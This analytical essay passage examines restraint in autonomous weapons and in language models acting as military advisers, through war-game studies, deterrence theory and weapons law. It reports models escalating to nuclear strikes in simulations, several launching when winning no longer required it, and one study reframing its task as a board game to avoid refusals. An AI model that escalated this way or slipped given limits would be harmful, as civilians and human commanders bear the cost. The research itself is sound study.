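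In 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants. Failures like these are Arkin's main reason for building the governor. A robot feels no anger, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it is certain.

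This argument is strongest when machines are compared with frightened or vengeful troops. It is weaker when they are compared with people like Thompson, because a machine without anger also has no pity, and its restraint extends only as far as its rules. Arkin's group tried to make up for part of this lack with a form of artificial guilt. The software keeps a running value that rises when a strike does more damage than predicted, and it disables weapons as the value passes set thresholds, in effect limiting the total unexpected harm.

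Unlike soldiers, machines that share software also tend to fail together. Temperaments vary in a company of a hundred people, and one of them may object to an order that the rest accept. A hundred drones with the same software will respond to the same situation in the same way. None of them will break a correct limit in a rage, but if the limit is wrong, none of them will override it to protect civilians.

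### Language models and the law of targeting

A governor needs written rules. Language models learn something about the laws of war from their training data, so they might show restraint without a separate component. Drinkall's benchmark tested this in simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1.

Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six fictional countries, all run by the same model. It began when one country launched a surprise air and missile attack on another. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 and could also send messages. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a power plant or a port, which may or may not be legal to attack. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten times each in the South China Sea,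 the Middle East and Eastern Europe settings.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference between Llama-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in civilian strikes was statistically significant, but the differences in dual-use strikes were not. The region had little effect on how often the models attacked civilian targets.

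All three models became less restrained as the crisis went on. At least one country attacked a civilian target in 2.5 percent of the first four turns and in 25.3 percent of the last five. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike a casualty score, based on past attacks on similar targets. The average deaths per strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7.

The list stated plainly that the civilian strikes would harm civilians, so poor sensing can't explain these choices. A fixed limit would have kept the civilian figures at zero. Their rise over time looks more like restraint treated as a price that growing stakes outweigh, although the models may just have been continuing an escalating story the way such stories usually go.

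The set-up probably encouraged violence. Half of the available actions were strikes, and the printed instructions told the models to treat their decisions as if they affected real lives but didn't state the law. The casualty scores are averages of three of the deadliest recorded attacks in each category. No human players faced the same choices, so there is no human baseline. Drinkall presents the results as a way to compare models and does not claim to predict what a military version would do.

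GPT-4o doesn't seem to have lacked knowledge of the law. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military rules, and GPT-4o tied for the highest score, at 95.4 percent. Some of the questions concern office ethics, and none puts anything at stake for the model, so the tests aren't directly comparable. But a model can pick the right rule from three options and still order a strike that breaks it. Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as a sign that a model is ready for autonomous use.

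Newer models did better, though far from perfectly, on a test closer to planning. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 percent of the cases where a legal constraint arose, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31.0 to 38.5 percent. Compressing the weakest of these further, as a developer might to fit it on a small device, reduced its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 percent.

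Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that models that violate a constraint have usually failed to notice it rather than knowingly broken it, because models that named more of the constraints also complied more often. This correlation is weak evidence, since a more capable model would probably do better at both. Compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when five of the models could first reason at length. Three of the tested language models did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers.

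The models sometimes declined to answer, which is a kind of limit, but not one that matches the limits set by law. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable.

Training can produce something closer to a fixed limit. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that Claude never went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike in simulated nuclear crises, and attributes this ceiling to training. The ceiling held in the conditions tested, but this does not guarantee that nothing could outweigh it.

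### Is a fixed limit only a very high price?

A ban on bombing hospitals looks like a counterexample to the third premise of the sceptical argument, so the argument's defenders have to show that the ban is really a price or another proxy goal.

A very high price doesn't behave like a usable limit, even if it exceeds the value of any target. Suppose no target is ever worth more than a million points, and the planner loses two million if a strike kills more than five people. No gain can cover that loss, but every strike has some chance of causing it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 2,000 points, which rules out nearly every ordinary target but still permits a strike worth 3,000. An infinite penalty would forbid every strike that carries any such risk.

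A usable limit has to apply to the risk itself, for example by forbidding any strike with more than a 1 percent chance of killing more than five people. This is a fixed limit rather than a price, because no gain can raise the 1 percent. But it has an awkward consequence, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out for absolute moral rules in 2006. The rule allows two strikes with a 0.6 percent chance each, although together they carry a risk of about 1.2 percent, which it would forbid in a single strike. A budget for risk across the campaign would deal with this, much as a budget for deaths deals with the hundred strikes.

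A limit relies on estimates and maps that can be wrong, but this doesn't make it a proxy goal, because a planner doesn't try to bring a limit about. A planner whose goal is to minimise the number of strikes that kill more than five people would have a reason to shoot down another unit's drone on its way to such a strike, or even to make one such strike itself if that prevented two others. A limit on the planner's own strikes gives it no reason to do either. Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called such limits "side constraints".

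So the premise fails for limits on targets, as it did for time limits and orders to stop. This doesn't defeat the conclusion that instrumental objectives alone can't yield stable restraint. The ban works because the system doesn't treat it as a means of destroying the radar, so a designer who adds it has accepted that the objective wasn't enough to ensure restraint.

People may still have purely instrumental reasons for adding a fixed limit. A government that cared only about winning might want to keep its allies, or hope that the enemy will spare the government's own hospitals in return. It might decide that a machine that never bombs hospitals serves these ends better than one that recalculates whether to bomb each one. The limit then serves the government's ends but is fixed for the machine, like the software lock that keeps a ceasefire until six in the evening. Instrumental reasons can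 therefore lead people to build in restraint that the planner's own comparisons would never produce.

That restraint binds the planner, but the government can still lift it. If the allies leave or the enemy starts bombing hospitals, the reason for the ban disappears. In a design like Arkin's, two people with the right permissions can then remove the rule before the next mission.

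## Restraint between opponents and the evidence from war games

Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other's troops. One reason was that each expected the other to retaliate with gas. Such restraint can rest entirely on what each side expects to gain or lose, without any concern for the people it protects. This is the best reason to think that a system with purely instrumental objectives could show restraint.

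Holding back for this reason isn't restraint as defined earlier, because it serves the objective better than using more force would. But it protects people just as well while it lasts, and it doesn't require anyone to give the system other values.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such limits in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies still share an interest in avoiding the outcomes worst for both. They often can't negotiate openly, so each has to guess which limit the other expects. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to agree on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, because it stood out and they expected the other person to notice that too.

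He thought limits in war work in a similar way. "No gas" is a simple rule, and everyone can tell when someone has broken it. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and two enemies are unlikely to answer them the same way. The Yalu River, on the Chinese border, was a natural limit in the Korean War for the same reason. A limit of forty strikes a day would be useless between enemies, because neither would guess the number and a forty-first strike could be a counting error.

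Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that arms control rests on the same idea, that war has outcomes both sides prefer to others. They also explain why limits on AI are hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what a neural network will do. An enemy could therefore recognise a limit on a weapon's visible behaviour, such as staying south of a river, much more easily than a limit in its software.

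### When holding back pays

Suppose two sides are fighting over an island, and each could also attack the other's home ports. A day's fighting is worth the following to one side:

| | Enemy spares the ports | Enemy attacks the ports |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the ports | 3 | 0 |
| Attack the ports | 5 | 1 |

If the war lasted only one day, each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did. But suppose that after each day there is a probability *p* that the war continues, and that each side spares the ports until the other attacks them, then attacks every day afterwards. Sparing the ports is worth 3 / (1 − *p*) in total. Attacking is worth 5 today and 1 on each later day, or 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*) in total. Sparing the ports is at least as good when *p* is 0.5 or more. When *p* is 0.9, sparing them is worth 30 and attacking is worth 14.

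This restraint is purely instrumental and depends on three conditions. Both sides must give enough weight to future outcomes, each must read the other's actions correctly, and a side that is attacked must be able to respond in time.

A government can care about the future even when its planner's calculation leaves it out. If the planner's score covers only a two-hour mission, the enemy's reprisals next week do not affect it, so for the planner *p* is close to zero. If both sides know which day is the last, neither has a reason to hold back on that day. Neither then has anything to lose by attacking the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

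Speed makes misreading more dangerous. Suppose one comparison of sensor reports in 10,000 produces a false report of an attack, and a single false report ends the restraint for good. The restraint then lasts about 27 years on average if officers compare reports once a day, but only about 28 hours if two automated systems compare them every ten seconds. Restraint would last longer under a more forgiving rule, such as answering one attack with one attack and then stopping, but an enemy who knew about extra leniency could exploit it.

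The threat of retaliation also disappears if the first attack destroys the other side's ability to retaliate. In the example, a side that could disable the enemy's forces in one surprise attack would get 5 every day instead of 3, so it would attack at any value of *p*. Schelling described how this can drive even a reluctant side to strike, because it fears that the other is about to strike for the same reason. Fast weapons strengthen that fear by leaving people less time to check whether it is justified.

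### Flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how these failures could combine. He calls the result a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within a few minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

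A military version might begin with two fleets of uncrewed boats in disputed waters. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other side's software classifies the turn as an attack run and jams the boat's radio. The first fleet's software treats jamming as preparation for an attack, so it fires. Every system has followed its instructions, and the two governments learn of the battle after they have lost ships. No authority can halt both fleets the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and a sinking, unlike a trade, cannot be cancelled.

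*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article about the institutions on which military automation depends, questions an assumption behind such fears by arguing that people may be unable to build systems that replace human judgement in war. Commercial AI has plenty of data, many chances to practise and a stable legal order, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. The article revisits the case of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions or know the enemy's decoys beforehand. He wrote that military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, sometimes after flying out to a ship by helicopter, and that they would have no chance to do this in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

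This is a good reason to doubt that automated war would go as its planners hope, but a weaker reason to dismiss flash war, which requires only that both sides field software they haven't tested well enough. A stronger argument against flash war is that boats and trucks take time to reach each other, so people will often have minutes or hours to intervene. Flash war is most plausible where people lack that time, as in missile defence or attacks on computer networks.

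### The games at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a research institute then funded by the US Air Force, built two versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s. Its mathematicians simplified international politics into quantities they could calculate. Its social scientists designed a realistic game with freer play, in which people played governments and had to deal with history, culture and psychology.

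*Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the two games, reports that the mathematicians' version went nuclear several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

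The history argues that self-interest alone can't explain this difference, since it should have produced restraint in both games. It attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions, even though the surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral arguments. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the games also differed in their rules. Davison's observation is better evidence, because it compares the same people inside and outside the game.

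*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game about a future crisis in Asia. Human players commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they allowed their systems in order to signal resolve. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Because the machines behaved as the game's designers expected, the game is better evidence about the people who commanded them than about the machines themselves.

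### Language models as opposing leaders

The first well-known experiment that put language models in charge of countries is now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, each play all eight countries in simulated crises lasting 14 days. Every model escalated early on, some suddenly, and a few went as far as using nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive. Developers have long since replaced these models, but Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones in 2025, and that better reasoning did not reduce it.

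Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the fullest study of opposing models in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

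The design allows a rough test of Schelling's conditions. Nine games had no deadline apart from a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, so the future mattered less as the deadline approached. Half of those twelve, however, ended in a knockout well before the deadline. Each model also played one game against itself, and the table excludes those games.

| Model | Actions that matched announcements | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
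|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a battlefield nuclear strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest for mineral deposits, it reasoned on the last turn that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. The calculation about the ports predicts this behavior on a final day. But the average level of force that Claude and Gemini chose hardly changed with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

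Playing without a deadline didn't ensure mutual restraint either. When GPT-5.2 played itself without one, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for 40 turns. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When the two models played each other, GPT-5.2 generally stayed restrained while it lost territory, and Claude pressed its advantage. The kind of restraint Schelling described works because each side is ready to stop holding back if the other does. GPT-5.2 held back even when Claude didn't, which gave Claude no reason to show restraint.

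Misread signals were common. At low levels of force, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at intermediate levels it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. In 86 percent of games, the simulation also produced accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model was told. Both times GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action, which an accident escalated. Threats seldom worked. After nuclear-level actions, including threats, opponents reduced their level of force only 25 percent of the time.

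No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. This and the frequency of nuclear escalation are the study's most alarming findings, but the game's rules probably contributed to both. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to its lead, and civilian deaths didn't affect the result. In several scenarios, the models were told that backing down would be disastrous. The often repeated figure that 95 percent of games reached tactical nuclear use includes every game with an action ranked at or above a battlefield nuclear strike. Two of those actions only threaten cities, so a few of these games may have involved no nuclear strike.

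### Telling a model to de-escalate

If a model escalates too readily, the easiest remedy is to tell it not to. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They had Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, play all eight countries, and ran each version ten times from a neutral start. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

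| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to balance its objectives against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |

A request to consider de-escalation lowered the countries' escalation score on the last day by 42 percent, although they still escalated over the 14 days. It also eliminated nuclear actions, which had already been rare, at 0.08 per country per game. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

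Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. It covers one model, and it doesn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so it can't show what they gave up through restraint. More importantly, all eight countries received the same instruction to consider de-escalation. A government can give that instruction only to its own adviser, and GPT-5.2's defeats show what may happen when only one side holds back.

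Reducing randomness makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is peaceful. The request that worked best did so by giving the model something to consider besides its objectives.

### An enemy who cannot hit back

An experiment can separate restraint from fear of retaliation only if the opponent can't retaliate. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models against such an opponent. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last of ten rounds of a contest for a resource. Alpha could win at once by launching a nuclear attack that would eliminate its rival, Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. The instructions stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. None of Schelling's conditions held, because there was no later round, nothing to signal and nobody left to respond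 after an attack.

Each model made the decision 30 times in each situation. Five of the nine launched at these rates:

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |

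Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 also launched every time in English when Alpha was already winning. Touchent describes this launch as unnecessary except to remove all uncertainty, but the rules left none. A side gained ground only by choosing a higher level of force than its opponent, and Beta couldn't go above level 8, full-scale conventional war. Alpha could therefore protect its lead of 55 percent to 10 by choosing level 8, so the goal of winning gave it no reason either to launch or to refrain.

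The models that held back usually had some other reason. In English, when Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the other 17. In Japanese, it mentioned the "moral cost" of a launch, although the prompt had not suggested one. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus declined to launch in more than half its Japanese runs, and in one of them it wrote that Alpha accepted defeat. Gemini Pro instead gave strategic reasons in Japanese, arguing that a launch was unnecessary, but it still launched every time when Alpha was losing or level.

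This restraint was fragile. In a separate test of the winning case, Claude Sonnet's launch rate was 40 percent when an English prompt didn't specify a reasoning language, 93 percent when the prompt told it to reason in English, and 37 percent when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. A Claude model translated the prompts, which may have influenced the results, but Gemini Pro showed a similar effect.

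### How the question shapes the answer

A model can appear reckless in one experiment and cautious in another. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, or threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They used nuclear force in less than 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They threatened it in 8 to 22 percent.

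GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies. It launched in every English run of Touchent's test, reached the nuclear threshold in all of Payne's deadline games, and almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark. It had no points to win in the benchmark's scenarios, while in the other two studies it was told to compete. A launch rate therefore reflects a model's instructions and rules for winning as well as the model itself.

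Models often answered identical questions differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. In 24 percent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A staff officer who asks once could therefore receive a recommendation that the model would not repeat if asked again. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States, although some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine.

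Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared them with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. That comparison used older models and included no nuclear options. None of the three 2026 studies had human players, so nobody knows how often people would have launched under Touchent's rules, though the mathematicians' game at RAND suggests that some might have.

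All of these experiments are role-play. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the set-up avoided refusals that a real user might have met. A deployed adviser would also have its own instructions, documents and tools. Developers have since replaced many of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released successors to the three that Payne tested, and the August benchmark used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer their makers' newest.

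### Between advice and action

A model's recommendation to launch must pass through staff officers, lawyers, commanders and ministers before it leads to an attack, and any of them can refuse. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* adds that automation usually creates more work for people, who have to supply data, repair faults and interpret results. On this view, armed forces that adopt AI will need more institutions around it.

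The objection is strong against any claim that these experiments predict a nuclear war started by a chatbot, but weaker against the concern that AI advice could gradually change how people make decisions. If an AI adviser includes a nuclear threat among its options in a fifth of crises, a staff may start to see such threats as ordinary, even if it rejects most of them. Officers who receive a finished recommendation may also feel less of the responsibility that made RAND's players cautious. And these institutions can't act in time to stop a weapon that selects its own target without a radio link, or two automated defences that exchange fire in seconds.

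### Restraint in a system built only to win

On the win-only reading of "purely instrumental", a system holds back only as far as doing so helps it win. Touchent's test comes closest to testing this directly, and most of the models did launch when that was the only way to win. Several also launched when they had already won, even though winning no longer required it. Claude's refusals aren't evidence that instrumental restraint works, because its reasoning cited moral costs that weren't part of the objective. Payne likewise suspects that training explains why GPT-5.2 held back, though he can't prove it from outside the company.

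The results do not refute Schelling. Payne's rules rewarded the side that escalated further, and Touchent's removed the possibility of retaliation, so neither gave mutual restraint much chance to benefit both sides. A fairer test would combine three conditions that none of these studies combined: heavy losses for both sides from escalation, a limit that each side could recognise, and an unknown end date.

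Even if models did well in such a test, their restraint would protect only people whose side could retaliate, which may not include the farmer who lives near the bridge.

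## Limits of time, place and target in doctrine and law

A sea mine with a timer that disarms it is harmless to all ships once the time runs out. The timer protects a fishing boat even if the mine can't distinguish it from a warship and the crew have no navy that could retaliate. States have relied on limits like this for more than a century, and they are now arguing about which ones autonomous weapons should have.

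### Mines and torpedoes that become harmless

The oldest treaty rules of this kind are in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, on automatic contact mines at sea. Article 1 forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss their target.

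An engineer can build each of these rules into the weapon with a clock, a switch on the mooring cable or a valve that sinks a torpedo at the end of its run. The time limit for unanchored mines begins when the user loses control of them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so it was already out of its user's control when it took off. Its battery limited the flight, but nobody had to decide how long it could safely remain out of contact.

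The convention is much weaker on anchored mines that stay in place. States only have to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time and to remove their own mines after the war. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, so the magnetic mines of the Second World War fell outside its wording.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 percent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential part, such as a battery, is exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The same standards apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced, marked and monitored areas.

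If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and up to 10 may still be able to kill after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 percent of the mines that didn't destroy themselves.

Scattered anti-vehicle mines have a looser standard with no figures. As far as feasible, they must have a back-up that disables them when the mine "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was placed in position". A system that could detect when its purpose had ended would shut down at that point, but a mine can't detect whether a road still matters. Its designers or users have to guess how many days the purpose will last and set the mechanism to match, so the mine may stop working while the road still matters or remain dangerous for weeks after the fighting has moved elsewhere.

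Field results can be far worse than test results. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used about 118,000 landmines designed to destroy themselves within hours or days. The Pentagon put their failure rate at 1 in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand in one of Kuwait's seven sectors. Some may never have armed and others probably had dead batteries, but a clearance team has to treat each one as live. The number found would also be well below the 10 percent failure rate that the protocol later allowed.

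In September 2022, a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper off the port of Constanța. The mine would almost certainly have been harmless by then if its makers had followed the 1907 rules, whether it had broken loose or someone had set it adrift.

Many governments decided that self-destruct timers weren't enough. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. But governments can leave the treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were doing so because of the threat from Russia.

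### Rules of engagement and the end state

Armed forces also limit missions through orders. Rules of engagement, which set out when and within what limits troops may fight, are often stricter than the law. A government may forbid its troops to fire across a border, for example, because it doesn't want another country to enter the war.

The end state is the set of conditions that must hold for the commander's objectives to count as achieved. When an army closes a bridge during an evacuation, the rules of engagement might require a warning shot before any other fire and forbid all fire near a clinic. The end state might be that the town is empty and the last convoy is beyond the hills. A lieutenant who knows the end state can reopen the bridge at two o'clock if those conditions are met by then, even though the staff expected to keep it closed until six.

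Rules of engagement are much easier to give to a machine than an end state. Software can store a border as a line on a map, and it can require a warning shot. But if the order is to hold a bridge until a town is empty, someone has to look at the town and report that everyone has left. The end state also sometimes changes without a new order, as when the commander learns that a second town needs the same road. A human unit can often work out from this whether to keep holding the bridge.

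Both kinds of limit can go out of date while a weapon is out of contact. If headquarters tightens the rules of engagement at noon, a drone with no radio that it launched at eleven will still follow the old ones. A short flight limits how long the drone can act on outdated rules.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

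A weapon without a radio can't obtain additional input, so it has to stop. This default is sound because losing contact never authorizes the weapon to continue. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for a month can comply with this requirement, although the law of armed conflict may still forbid the mission.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which includes the check that the weapon is designed to stop on time. The general policy would still require that design, but the weapon could be fielded without any senior official having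 checked for it.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons. It also treats safety partly as a trade-off. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly states that this doesn't mean never attacking. The requirement to stop is fixed, but the weapon's users weigh the remaining risk against the mission.

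The review may also have been little used in its early years. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that an official named Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, although the first version of the rules dated from 2012.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), but that wording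 doesn't settle whether the rule on time and area will survive. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement.

Joint doctrine may be moving in the same direction. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, a Russian news report, quotes a US document according to which fully autonomous systems may become necessary because future combat will be fast and adversaries are advancing. It also relays a Pentagon official's assurance that current systems don't select and attack targets by themselves. As a second-hand account, the report is weak evidence of what the doctrine permits.

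Software suppliers have also tried to set limits. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department had already adopted a policy of requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The June memorandum goes further and, according to Mondaq, requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially modify it.

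A supplier's limit would have restrained the government as well as the machine, unlike a sealed timer or a revisable directive. That is also the strongest objection to it, because an unelected company could then switch off a country's defences during a war.

### Orders for a system out of contact

An advance control directive is a set of orders that people write and authorise before a system goes where they can't reach it or acts faster than they can follow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that doctors might otherwise give them when they can no longer speak for themselves.

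Commanders would prepare the orders with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a cyber attack so that people could judge each step, and speed up a months-long underwater patrol so that its rare decisions came close together. The resulting document would describe the system, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the system would compare its situation with the scenarios in the document and act within the limits set for them.

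Devitt gives three relatively uncontroversial uses: robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, automatic defence against cyber attacks, and smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship. A navy that wanted to stop one particular freighter could order the torpedo to stay within a strip of sea 20 kilometres long, attack only the propeller of a ship with that freighter's sound, and sink itself after 40 minutes. The orders would also need a clause for anything the planners hadn't foreseen, such as two ships with nearly the same sound. If that clause is "do not attack", the navy loses a torpedo when such a case arises, but if it is "attack the nearer ship", the torpedo could kill a neutral crew.

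Planners must also consider harm from inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should reveal its position to help civilians on a stranded boat. Planners can ignore this question for a torpedo, but a patrol vessel that spends three months at sea may well encounter such a boat.

The medical precedent is not very encouraging. Devitt reports much evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because clinical conditions near the end of life change quickly and in ways patients hadn't considered. War is probably no more predictable. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly caused a British disaster.

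Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited, and that an autonomous system will not be able to change its mind about the agreement or deviate from the authorised actions. This is true of a torpedo with a fixed set of responses, but it is an assumption when applied to a system that plans its own actions. Language-model agents have broken limits given to them in words, so their makers would have to build the limits into software or hardware that the agents can't alter.

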